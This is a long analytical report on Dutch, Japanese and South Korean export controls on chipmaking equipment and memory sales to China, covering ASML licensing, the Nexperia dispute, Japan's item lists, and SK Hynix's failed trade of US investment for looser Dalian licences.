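In October 2023 the United States restricted sales of some of ASML's less advanced immersion machines when the buyer was one of a limited number of advanced factories. ASML had to apply to the US government for a licence for those sales, even though it was a Dutch company shipping Dutch machines from the Netherlands.

The September 2024 extension changed that by raising the overlay limit to 2.40 nanometres, which brought the NXT:1970i and 1980i under Dutch licensing. The American licence requirement does not apply to these machines if the exporting country requires its own licence, so ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one. It said the change would "harmonize the approach" to licensing and that it did not expect its earnings to be affected.

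Reinette Klever, then trade minister, gave security as the reason. The explanatory note to the order, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), argues that these machines too can help make chips for advanced military uses. But sovereignty must have been part of the attraction. By adopting a control that the US wanted, the Dutch government regained the power to license these machines, which the US had taken from it. Dutch officials could then approve a sale that American officials might have refused, but only as long as the US continued to accept a Dutch licence as sufficient.

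### From measuring equipment to an EU-wide list

The April 2025 extension covers equipment and software used alongside lithography machines, including inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, systems that measure the alignment of layers to within half a nanometre, software that optimises DUV patterns, and more types of deposition and cleaning equipment. The order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), also covers equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by 1 percent or more. Without that clause, a factory could have bought upgrades to increase the output of machines it already owned. Even so, the Dutch government (2025) described the package as "only a very limited number of technologies and goods".

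A national control list applies when goods leave the EU but not when they move within it, so a company could in principle send a machine to another member state and export it from there. Other governments may copy a Dutch control, but when the Dutch government was preparing the first rule, it told the lower house of parliament that it was unsure they would, because so few countries have this equipment.

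In September 2025 the European Commission added the newer immersion machines to the EU's common list, with effect from November 15. The older immersion machines and the inspection equipment stayed on the Dutch list, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). So two years after the Netherlands acted alone, every EU country had to require a licence for the most capable DUV machines, though each still decides whether to grant one.

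### What "country-neutral" means

The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) called the first rule "country-neutral", a phrase Schreinemacher had already used and later ministers have repeated. The exporter must name the final destination and the end-user, and customs officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of the machine's intended use.

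Officials then judge each application separately. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) therefore concludes that the measure "is not an export ban". Unlike the American system, which presumes denial, the Dutch system formally has no default answer, and a Chinese factory that makes chips for washing machines has a real chance of approval.

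Dutch policy on EUV machines has never named China, but ASML has shipped none to a Chinese customer under it. Ministers have been fairly open about why they have refused other licences. In February 2024 Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then trade minister, told parliament that China was seeking Dutch lithography expertise "to promote self-sufficiency in its military-technical development", according to The Japan Times (2024).

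In written answers to the MP Laurens Dassen in October 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, Klever said that security was the deciding factor, although the government also paid attention to business interests such as a level playing field (Dassen and Klever, 2024). She had not studied how granting or refusing particular licences would affect Dutch competitiveness, and said this played no part in the decisions. When Dassen asked whether the Americans had offered anything in return for the new controls, she declined to discuss talks with foreign partners.

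Washington is right to worry that the doctrine relies on what buyers say they will do and on how well Dutch officials can check, since an immersion machine can make older chips or fairly advanced ones. Officials can attach conditions to a licence, but it is hard to check from The Hague whether a factory in Shanghai is meeting them. Still, the Dutch are unlikely to give the doctrine up easily. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May 2026 that it follows from EU law, while objecting to an American bill that would require country-wide controls and a presumption of denial (*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026).

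### May ASML service machines in China?

ASML can still service its machines, but it needs Dutch licences for many of the parts, software and technical information involved. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis, says ASML can still service machines even in factories known to make advanced-node chips, though it doesn't mention Dutch licences. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that a servicing licence was not renewed, which suggests otherwise.

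The allegation seems to go back to an August 2024 Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. According to *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024), Bloomberg reported only that the government planned not to renew the servicing licences for ASML's best DUV machines when they expired. Washington had certainly been asking for something similar. Sterling (2024) wrote in April that the Dutch cabinet was reluctant to make a blanket decision but would probably be slow to approve Chinese maintenance requests and quick to deny them.

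The government's statements don't indicate a general cut-off of servicing and spare parts. In September 2024 the foreign ministry told Reuters that servicing fell under the existing licence requirement and indicated it planned no additional restrictions, as AJOT reported. Dassen then asked Klever whether the government intended to stop renewing licences for spare parts. She answered that a licence requirement does not mean licences are no longer granted, and that officials assess each application individually. In November 2025 ASML told the current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) that it exports only machines and parts that have a valid Dutch licence or don't need one.

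*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) describes a licence requirement for maintaining delivered machines as something the American bill might introduce. This is consistent with Klever's statement that servicing was already under control, because Dutch law controls exports of specially designed parts, software and technology for listed machines, but not the maintenance work itself. According to ChinaTalk, ASML hires many of its service engineers in China. If one of them repairs a machine in Shanghai with an ordinary part and knowledge already in China, there is no export from the Netherlands for the Dutch government to license.

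Individual decisions are mostly confidential, so The Hague may have refused parts for particular factories, and the allegation may well be true for a customer or two. But it is wrong as a description of Dutch policy, which allows servicing under license. Ending that servicing is a large part of what Washington now wants from the Dutch.

### How much ASML earns in China

Estimates of China's share of ASML's 2025 sales range from 27 percent to nearly a third, mainly because the company reports sales in two ways. "Net system sales" covers machines, while "total net sales" also includes servicing, parts and upgrades. China accounts for a smaller share of this additional revenue, which depends on all the machines customers have bought over the years.

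China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Its share of total sales was 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. For 2025, the MP Michiel Hoogeveen gave 33 percent in his questions to Sjoerdsma, which fits the share of system sales, while CSIS gave 27 percent, which fits the share of total sales. The 27 percent may instead be a quarterly figure mistaken for the annual one, because China's share of system sales was also 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025, before jumping to 42 percent in the third, according to The Edge Singapore.

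In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). Hoogeveen put the company's forecast for China at about 20 percent of total sales. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) reported total sales of €9.3 billion, so China brought in roughly €1.9 billion that quarter if the forecast held. Chinese sales over the previous three years averaged about €2.25 billion a quarter, based on Digital Pakistan's total of €27 billion. Sales to China would then have fallen much less in euros than as a share of the total, because sales elsewhere have grown.

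China's share of ASML's sales peaked in 2024, the first full year of the Dutch rule, when Chinese factories were stockpiling and buying many machines the rule didn't cover. ASML has lost some sales because of the Dutch controls, but it has not yet lost the Chinese market. The Dutch government's agreement to these controls is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a measure that made ASML lose that market.

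### What happened with Nexperia

The most expensive Dutch move against a Chinese company involved Nexperia, not ASML. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule that Washington issued on September 29, 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

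A day later the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act, which allowed him to block decisions by Nexperia's management. He said he feared the company would move technology and production capacity out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, over how he ran the company. CSIS attributes the Dutch intervention partly to American pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule.

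China responded in early October by restricting exports of Nexperia's products. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends most of them to China to be cut and packaged, so carmakers soon began to run short of chips, and Honda shut down production in Mexico. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that China had imposed a licence requirement on a single company, not an export ban, which is almost word for word how Dutch ministers describe their own controls on ASML. It added that the economic damage would be large if licences came late or not at all.

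Chips began to move again in November, after Beijing started granting exemptions. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order. Wingtech still did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures stayed in place, and the company's Dutch and Chinese parts kept fighting over supplies and control. The Affiliates Rule had helped start the dispute that the Dutch took on, but by then Washington had suspended the rule under its own deal with China.

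The Nexperia dispute is limited evidence of how China would respond to further export controls, because seizing control of a Chinese-owned company is a much more aggressive step than refusing to license a machine. Beijing had reacted to the ASML controls of 2024 and 2025 mainly with protests, and The Hague didn't loosen those controls after the dispute. But China's ambassador had warned in 2023 that China "won't just swallow this", and Nexperia showed Dutch ministers how quickly China could act on such a warning and that factories in other countries would suffer too. They had also seen that Washington could not be relied on to keep up the policy whose consequences the Netherlands was bearing. Both lessons give The Hague reason to keep its measures narrow and to want more than a request from Washington before taking the next one.

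## Japan: item lists without naming China

Like the Netherlands, Japan carried out its side of the January 2023 agreement with a list of machines. Since July 23, 2023, companies have needed a licence to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment from Japan to any country. The rules affected about ten Japanese firms and covered a broader range of equipment than expected, according to Taipei Times (2023). The biggest of these firms is Tokyo Electron. Nikon makes lithography machines, Screen makes equipment for cleaning wafers, and Lasertec makes machines that inspect masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern.

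The Japanese government was as discreet as the Dutch. In February 2023, weeks after the agreement, trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura said that Japan "has not made decisions on any policy" to tighten its restrictions on this equipment, according to a transcript from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs the country's export controls. METI published the draft rule on March 31, and Nishimura then told reporters, "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures."

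### Which production steps the rule covers

The table takes its count by production step from the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) and its examples from *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a law firm's note by Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023).

| Step | Items | What happens to the wafer | Example of listed equipment |
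|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines add thin layers | Tools that lay down ruthenium or very pure tungsten |
| Lithography | 4 | Machines print the pattern | Immersion DUV machines; coaters for EUV |
| Etching | 3 | Machines cut the pattern into a layer | Tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines remove residues and oxides | Single-wafer cleaners that treat the surface before drying it |
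| Annealing | 1 | Heat repairs or improves a layer | Certain vacuum annealing tools |
| Inspection | 1 | None; this equipment checks masks | Testers for EUV masks |

The etching example shows how a narrow technical description can single out an advanced factory. To make the newest kind of transistor, a factory stacks alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon. A factory making chips for washing machines doesn't need to do this.

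Five of the 23 items are useful only with EUV lithography, and no Chinese factory has been able to buy an EUV machine. Japanese companies therefore had few sales to China to lose on those five, though the controls may slow China's efforts to develop its own EUV technology.

METI raised the number of controlled categories from 10 to 33 by rewriting the ordinance that sets out the details of an existing cabinet order. That order already covered equipment for making semiconductors, so the ministry did not need a new order or a new law.

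### How a rule for every country restricts China

Japan sorts countries into groups and makes exporting to some much easier than to others. To sell a listed etching machine to a customer in the United States, for example, Tokyo Electron can use a general bulk licence, which covers many shipments. For a second group of countries, it can use a bulk licence if it runs an export compliance programme.

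China is in a third group of countries, for which neither of the broader bulk licences is available. Tokyo Electron can apply for a narrower bulk licence that covers repeat sales to one established customer. Otherwise it must apply separately for each export.

The easier treatment covers 42 countries and territories. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a company that sells export compliance software, identifies them as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. China is among the roughly 160 others that face the stricter procedure. Few of those have factories that would use these machines, so the procedure mainly affects Chinese buyers, even though the item list doesn't name China.

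How much the rule restricts China depends on how METI handles licence applications. *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*, in The Spokesman-Review, reported that the Morningstar analyst Kazunori Ito made this point when the rule came out, warning that refusing every licence could hurt Japanese equipment makers as well as China. Japan reportedly did not adopt a presumption of denial. Hamamoto writes that advanced equipment bound for China faces "a high bar", but gives no approval or refusal rates.

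Japanese officials have defended applying the controls worldwide. One told Reuters, as Verdict reported, that there was "an odd discomfort" with the American rules and that a government could control an item without naming any country. The official added that Japan could not sanction a country unless it was directly involved in a conflict. Others pointed out that a worldwide rule also lets METI see sales to third countries that might make chips for military use. "China is not the only risk out there," one said, according to TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports*. That oversight is an advantage, but Japan introduced the rule after months of American lobbying about China.

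### What the Toshiba Machine affair left behind

Japan had tightened its export controls under American pressure before. In 1987 US intelligence discovered that the Toshiba Machine Company had sold the Soviet Union nine-axis milling machines, and the software to run them, for making submarine propellers. The sale clearly broke the rules of CoCom, the Western committee that the Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced.

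Allen and Goldston trace Japan's present system to that affair. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, the government made major changes to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, the 1949 law on which the chip controls are based. It also set up the Center for Information on Security Trade Control, a non-governmental body that supports the export control system. Japan still relies heavily on companies to police themselves and rewards those that do it well with bulk licences, probably in part because of the memory of one manufacturer causing a crisis with Washington.

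But the affair is a limited precedent for the chip controls. In 1987 a Japanese company had broken a rule that Japan had already agreed with its allies. In 2023 no international list covered the 23 items, and Nishimura said the new rule "complements the Wassenaar Arrangement". Japan went beyond the agreed lists, but it still used a technical list to do so.

### A machine that Japan controls and the Netherlands doesn't

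Take an older immersion lithography machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, which places each layer to within 3 nanometres of the one below. Japan uses the same modified formula as the Netherlands:

*0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres*

The result is below the limit of 45, so an exporter in Japan needs a licence. The Japanese rule has no further test, but the Dutch rule also limits this accuracy (the overlay). Even the higher limit of 2.40 nanometres that the Dutch adopted in September 2024 does not cover this machine. Exporting a machine with an overlay of 2 nanometres would have required a licence in Japan fourteen months before it did in the Netherlands.

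Japan was also ahead of the United States, whose October 2023 restrictions on older immersion machines covered only certain advanced factories. Two years later, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), was still recommending that the United States extend its country-wide controls to these machines.

Strict lithography controls probably cost Japan little in lost sales. The committee puts ASML's share of the lithography market at about 83 percent, so the Dutch had far more sales at stake. For ordinary equipment, Japan's rules are looser than those of the United States. An American company needs a licence to sell even an old, unlisted etching machine to a Chinese factory making advanced-node chips, while a Japanese company generally needs one only if it has reason to suspect a link to weapons.

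### What Japan added from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Japan began restricting exports of certain scanning electron microscopes, which can show structures too small for an ordinary microscope, and of technology for designing or making gate-all-around transistors. Making these new transistors requires the silicon-germanium etching step. Their gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side and so controls it better.

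Japan proposed the next package in January 2025. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes tighter restrictions on testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and chips. METI announced the final version on April 3, and it took effect on May 28. It covers certain photomasks, annealing machines and tools that reduce errors in lithography, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025). Press reports counted 21 new items, while China's commerce ministry spoke of more than ten. The ministry was probably counting only the items related to chips, since the package also covered quantum computers and their components.

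Japan also expanded its End User List, which names foreign organisations that might be involved in making weapons. In January 2025 it added 42 entities, bringing the total to 748 in 15 countries and regions, according to METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025). The additions included entities from China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Iran (Global Trade Alert, *Government adds 42 entities to the list of foreign organisations*, 2025). METI says the list is "not an embargo list". Exporters must apply for a licence to supply a listed buyer unless the goods will clearly not be used for weapons.

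That September, METI's next *Review of the End User List* (2025) added 87 entities, including some for the first time because of concerns about conventional weapons. The expanded list took effect on October 9, together with a broader change to Japan's "catch-all" controls, which apply to goods not on any control list. Exporters of ordinary chips and inspection equipment must now check who the buyer is and what the goods are for, even on sales to countries under no arms embargo, which Hamamoto notes include China. Previously, exporters had to do so for these countries only if METI notified them.

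These changes partly close one of the gaps Kevin Wolf described to the Senate in 2023, because Japanese law now requires exporters to check more about the buyer. But they are checking for military use, while the American rule covers any factory that makes advanced-node chips. A commercial factory in Shanghai could therefore be restricted under the American rule but not the Japanese one.

In February 2026 Japan extended its controls to equipment containing certain field-programmable gate arrays, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. These chips already needed a licence when sold alone, but building one into a larger product could exempt it. Hamamoto points out that Wassenaar members had not agreed to this control either. METI began consulting on further changes in October 2026, but they were still proposals in early November.

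### Why sales to China rose anyway

China accounted for about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024, although the 23-item rule had already been in force for five months when the year began. The pattern extended beyond Japan. The House committee collected data from Tokyo Electron, ASML and three American companies, which together have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market. Their combined revenue from China rose 66 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion.

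The rule's definition of equipment explains much of this. It covers machines with particular advanced features, but most steps in a chip factory can also be done with machines that lack them. Chinese companies were building many factories for older chips, which the governments had deliberately chosen not to restrict. The companies also had reason to buy early in case the next list was longer. METI can still approve sales that require a licence.

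Some of the unlisted equipment, which the committee calls "node-agnostic", can also help to make advanced chips. A factory can buy it for an older production line and later move or adapt it. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted in July 2026 that the three governments still had different equipment lists, end-user definitions and maintenance rules. Chinese companies could therefore buy from the supplier facing the loosest restrictions, or put the equipment in an older-chip factory that the rules didn't directly cover.

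Most of the increase in China's share of sales came from higher Chinese spending, and the rest came from weaker demand elsewhere. The committee says that China provided 39 percent of the five companies' revenue in 2024, and that this share had grown by 56 percent from 2022, when it would have been about 25 percent. Together with the dollar figures, this implies that their revenue from the rest of the world fell from about $69 billion to about $59 billion. Without that fall, the $38 billion of sales to China would have been about 36 percent of the total.

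The committee found that Tokyo Electron and ASML had substantially increased their revenue from "restricted" Chinese companies as Washington tightened its controls on American firms. SMIC and YMTC were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five equipment makers.

This is good evidence that the rules for American and foreign firms differ, but the committee's category of restricted companies is broad. It includes companies on a US investment blacklist and on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and neither list bans equipment sales. Some of the committee's figures also count companies as restricted for the whole period, even though Washington listed them only in December 2024. Incomplete data for early 2025 show that Tokyo Electron and ASML sold slightly less to restricted companies, but this is too little evidence to establish a trend.

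China's capacity to make advanced chips is a better measure of whether the Japanese rule works than total sales, most of which the rule was never meant to stop. The committee wants much tougher controls, but it concedes that this capacity has seen only limited growth and partly credits the American, Dutch and Japanese rules for that. Japan's contribution can't be separated from the others, but the Dutch refusal to supply EUV machines probably mattered more.

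### What China has threatened, and what it has done

China called Japan's first rule an abuse of trade policy. In July 2023, about three weeks before the rule took effect, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium products. This was much the same method as Japan's, which also required licences for particular items. Both metals are important in making chips. Nordot, a Japanese news service, described the move as apparent retaliation against the United States, while Domino Theory treats it as a response to the American, Dutch and Japanese controls together.

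Beijing objected again in April 2024, when Japan announced the plans that led to the September controls. China's commerce ministry warned that the plans would affect trade between Chinese and Japanese companies, according to TechNode (2024). In early September Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had privately promised "severe" economic retaliation if Japan further restricted equipment sales. Washington was then pressing Tokyo to limit what companies such as Tokyo Electron could sell to China.

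American and Japanese officials were also working on a plan to secure supplies of critical minerals, according to Verdict. The plan shows that Tokyo was worried about losing access to them. Losing Chinese orders would hurt equipment makers, but losing minerals could hurt much larger industries that gain nothing from those orders. Verdict notes that Toyota is deeply involved in Japan's chip policy and has invested in TSMC's campus in Kumamoto.

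Japan kept pursuing further curbs despite the threat. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to a senior American official, Tokyo had built a consensus for them across its government, so the prime minister's coming resignation should not affect the talks. METI proposed its next package less than five months later. China again promised "necessary measures", but it had shown no significant public reaction to the September 2024 controls.

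China's harshest measures followed a different dispute, over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's suggestion in November 2025 that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In February 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to a group of Japanese organisations. It put another 20, including Subaru and the electronics maker TDK, on a watch list with stricter licensing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list*. The ban also covers foreigners who pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to the listed organisations, according to China Services Info. China thus claims authority over goods outside its borders, which Japan's export law does not do.

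China added 20 more organisations to each list in June. Its stated aim was to curb Japan's "re-militarization" and nuclear ambitions, according to the state newspaper China Daily (*China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*, 2026). Thomson Reuters notes that organisations on the watch list can apply for removal if they cooperate with Chinese checks, which gives them a reason to reassure Beijing about their business.

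In September 2026 China also began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to lay down thin films on wafers, to pay cash deposits at rates of up to 99.2 percent while an anti-dumping investigation continues. Japan protested, as Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chip factories use, so some of the cost may fall on Chinese chipmakers.

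None of these 2026 measures is clear retaliation for chip controls. China's stated reasons were Japan's military policy and dumping, and Chan and Yamaguchi link the worsening relations to Takaichi's remark. The measures are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to another list of machines. Still, a Japanese minister considering such a list now has to assume that China, which already has the legal means to punish individual companies, might treat it as part of an existing dispute.

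### Japan has said little about the MATCH Act

The Japanese government appears to have taken no clear public position on the MATCH Act. The Dutch trade minister has criticised the bill in parliament. After a House committee approved it in April 2026, China's commerce ministry warned that it would disrupt supply chains.

Japan's past behaviour suggests that it would find unilateral American demands hard to accept. In July 2024 Washington threatened to apply American rules directly to foreign equipment makers if companies such as Tokyo Electron kept supplying China, and Tokyo Electron's shares fell by almost 7.5 percent. Japan and the Netherlands pushed back and won an exemption, according to TIMEWELL, which published Hamamoto's guide. Fortune reported that allies regarded the American rule as draconian. METI's April 2024 reform proposals called for "multilayered international collaboration",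 which is closer to negotiation among partners than to a deadline set by one of them.

Japan would probably find it easiest to add more machines to its list, which it has done repeatedly without new legislation and despite Chinese threats. A rule that named China or particular Chinese chipmakers would be a bigger change, and controls on Japanese engineers working in China might need new legal powers. Japan's silence on the bill is weak evidence of opposition, because Nishimura also said in February 2023 that nothing had been decided, and METI published the 23-item list the next month.

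## South Korea: memory makers with factories in China

South Korea was not part of the January 2023 agreement. It had less to offer than the Netherlands or Japan because none of the five leading makers of chipmaking equipment is Korean. But Samsung and SK Hynix buy a lot of that equipment and install some of it in their own factories in China. Like the Dutch and Japanese governments, Seoul has to consider what its companies may sell to Chinese customers, and it also has to worry about what equipment the two companies may send to their Chinese factories.

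### What the Chinese factories make

Samsung makes NAND flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. Allen and Goldston write that the two companies invested more than $20 billion to buy or build facilities in Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021. SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian factory from Intel for $9 billion in 2020. It took control shortly before Washington restricted the machines the factory needed, according to *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

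Korean firms have more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market and 51 percent of NAND sales, according to a US government finding cited in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). Those figures cover chips from all their factories, including the ones in South Korea.

A NAND chip stores data in cells stacked in layers, and manufacturers fit more data on each chip mainly by adding layers. To do that, a factory deposits many thin films and then etches deep, narrow holes through the whole stack. American and Japanese firms are strong in the machines for both steps, and ASML or Nikon supplies the DUV machines that print the patterns. The 2022 US rule treated NAND with 128 layers or more as advanced. A factory that keeps adding layers to stay competitive will therefore eventually fall under the rule, even if it only makes storage for phones and laptops. The newest DRAM is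 even harder to make in China because some of its layers require EUV machines, which Chinese factories can't get.

Chinese chipmaking machines can replace only some of the foreign ones. Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese machines in case Washington tightens its limits on exports and maintenance, according to the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026), which says they sell for 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones. But Chinese machines meet only about 1 percent of China's lithography needs, according to CSIS.

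In December 2025, Beijing also began requiring chip factories to source at least half of their equipment in China. CSIS writes that Samsung and SK Hynix have since received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines, but it doesn't specify which government granted them. If Beijing did, the factories need permission from both Washington and Beijing to install the same machine.

### From a one-year waiver to yearly licences

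Washington has changed the form of its permission twice since October 2022.

| Period | Form of permission | What the factories could receive |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | One-year authorisation | Equipment that the new controls would otherwise have restricted |
| From 2023 to the end of 2025 | Validated end-user status | Approved items without separate licences, with no yearly renewal |
| 2026 | Annual licences | Certain equipment and technology up to set quantities, but nothing to upgrade or expand a factory |
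| 2027 | Annual licence, under negotiation in November 2026 | Equipment to keep the Dalian factory going |

The one-year authorisation gave Washington leverage over Seoul. Companies plan chip factories years ahead, but this permission would lapse unless American officials renewed it.

Validated end-user status reversed the default, so the machines kept arriving unless Washington acted. To regain its leverage, Washington would have to revoke a permission held by an ally's companies, which is harder to do quietly than letting one expire. The United States also gave up this leverage before South Korea had adopted any comparable chip controls, so it did not get matching export rules in return.

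In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". The withdrawal took effect at the end of the year. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reports that the annual licences that replaced it limit quantities and do not cover upgrades or extra capacity. The companies now have to predict how many machines they will need, and American officials can review how the factories are developing every year.

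South Korea has some leverage because American data centres need its memory. CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and cites a forecast that data centres would account for 70 percent of memory demand that year. Cutting off parts to Korean factories in China during a shortage would also hurt American buyers. This probably helps explain why Washington replaced the factories' old status with licences instead of cutting them off. This argument is now weaker for NAND, because prices fell across all NAND products in November 2026.

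In early November SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for Dalian, and no decision appears to have been announced by early December. Even if approval eventually came, a long delay would be awkward for the company because a factory needs a steady supply of parts.

### SK Hynix's $45 billion offer

In the autumn of 2026 SK Hynix tried to trade investment in the United States for looser US restrictions on its production in China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York. In return, SK Hynix wanted licences to install American machines in empty factory space in Dalian and to make more advanced NAND there. The extra revenue would help pay for the New York factories.

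SK Hynix argued that it was only filling an existing cleanroom, while the US government saw the plan as a possible expansion or upgrade. Both descriptions are accurate, which is part of the difficulty with a licence that lets a factory keep operating but not expand.

Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. One of AsiaOne's unnamed sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, seemed excited about the investment at first. But in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American machines to upgrade or expand production in China. The Treasury would also have had to waive restrictions on investment abroad, and it was waiting to see what Commerce did.

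The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm dropped the New York plan on December 4, when the additional licences had still not been granted. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. One of the newspaper's sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed. SK Hynix had already suspended plans to list Solidigm on the US stock market. Although Solidigm had made the licences a condition, their absence was probably not the only reason it dropped the plan.

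The failed exchange is fairly good evidence that the limit on expansion is firm, since three months of talks and a very large investment didn't change it. Meanwhile the administration was threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they produced more in the United States, and the US Trade Representative had proposed extra duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products. Yet the administration was also blocking one of the ways SK Hynix hoped to pay for its US investment.

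South Korea's government hardly appears in the accounts of these talks. South Korean authorities had raised concerns about the listing of Solidigm, but on behalf of SK Hynix's shareholders. Validated end-user status and annual licences belong to companies, so the companies do much of the bargaining, and Washington can put pressure on South Korean industry without asking Seoul to adopt a policy.

### How the factories keep improving

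Despite the ban on upgrades, Samsung and SK Hynix are modernising production lines at their Chinese NAND factories and increasing their spending on equipment there through 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. In October the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ summarised a Reuters report to the same effect in *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). Samsung confirmed the work to Reuters and said it was cooperating closely with Washington.

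At least two explanations could reconcile this with the licence terms. Commerce may be more flexible about replacing machines on an existing line than about equipping empty factory space. A new etching machine is usually better than the one it replaces, so it's hard to maintain a factory for years without improving it. The companies may also be buying equipment from other countries. They need the annual licences for American equipment, but a Japanese machine can go to Xi'an or Dalian under Japanese rules.

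The reports don't include the amounts or the machines involved, so the balance between these two explanations is unclear. The balance matters a lot for what Seoul should want from its neighbours. If Japanese and Dutch equipment is keeping the factories competitive, South Korean companies benefit from the gap between the allied controls and the American ones, and would lose if it closed.

### The offer in the December 2024 rules

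On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment and over Korean HBM. The equipment rule applies when a machine passes a series of tests:

1. It is one of the types of equipment that the rule specifies.
2. It contains at least one chip that the rule counts as American.
3. It is going to a destination or buyer in China that the rule covers.
4. It does not come from a country that Washington has exempted for having equivalent controls.

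The second test excludes almost nothing, because any modern machine contains electronics and the rule treats practically every chip as American. Which countries' companies the rule affects therefore depends largely on the exemption, which Japan and the Netherlands received but South Korea did not.

If a Korean company and a Japanese company each want to sell a wafer-cleaning machine of a specified type to the same Chinese factory, the Japanese company applies to METI for a licence, while the Korean company applies to Washington. This is so even if the Korean government has no objection to the sale and doesn't require a licence. The US government then makes the decision instead of the Korean one, and the Korean company may lose the order.

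This in effect offers allied governments the power to decide on licences if they control the equipment themselves. The Dutch government had accepted a similar arrangement three months earlier, when it put two older ASML machines on its own control list and took over licensing decisions that Washington had been making. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, explained the purpose at a defence conference in December 2024, saying she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

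The offered exemption was less valuable to South Korea than to the Netherlands. ASML is the most valuable company in the Netherlands and earns a large part of its revenue in China, while South Korea has no toolmaker of comparable size. South Korea's main interest in chipmaking equipment is as a buyer, and an exemption for Korean-made machines would not have helped Samsung get more American ones.

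Washington also still decides what counts as "equivalent". Japan and the Netherlands qualified in 2024, but the MATCH Act would set them a deadline to do more or face American controls. Korean officials deciding whether to copy the Japanese list have to consider that an exemption might not last.

### Who decides on HBM sales to China?

The other half of the December 2024 rules probably mattered more to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix could no longer ship HBM to China without an American licence, even from a factory in South Korea. Chinese companies that design their own AI processors need this memory, so the two Korean firms lost unrestricted access to a market that was likely to grow.

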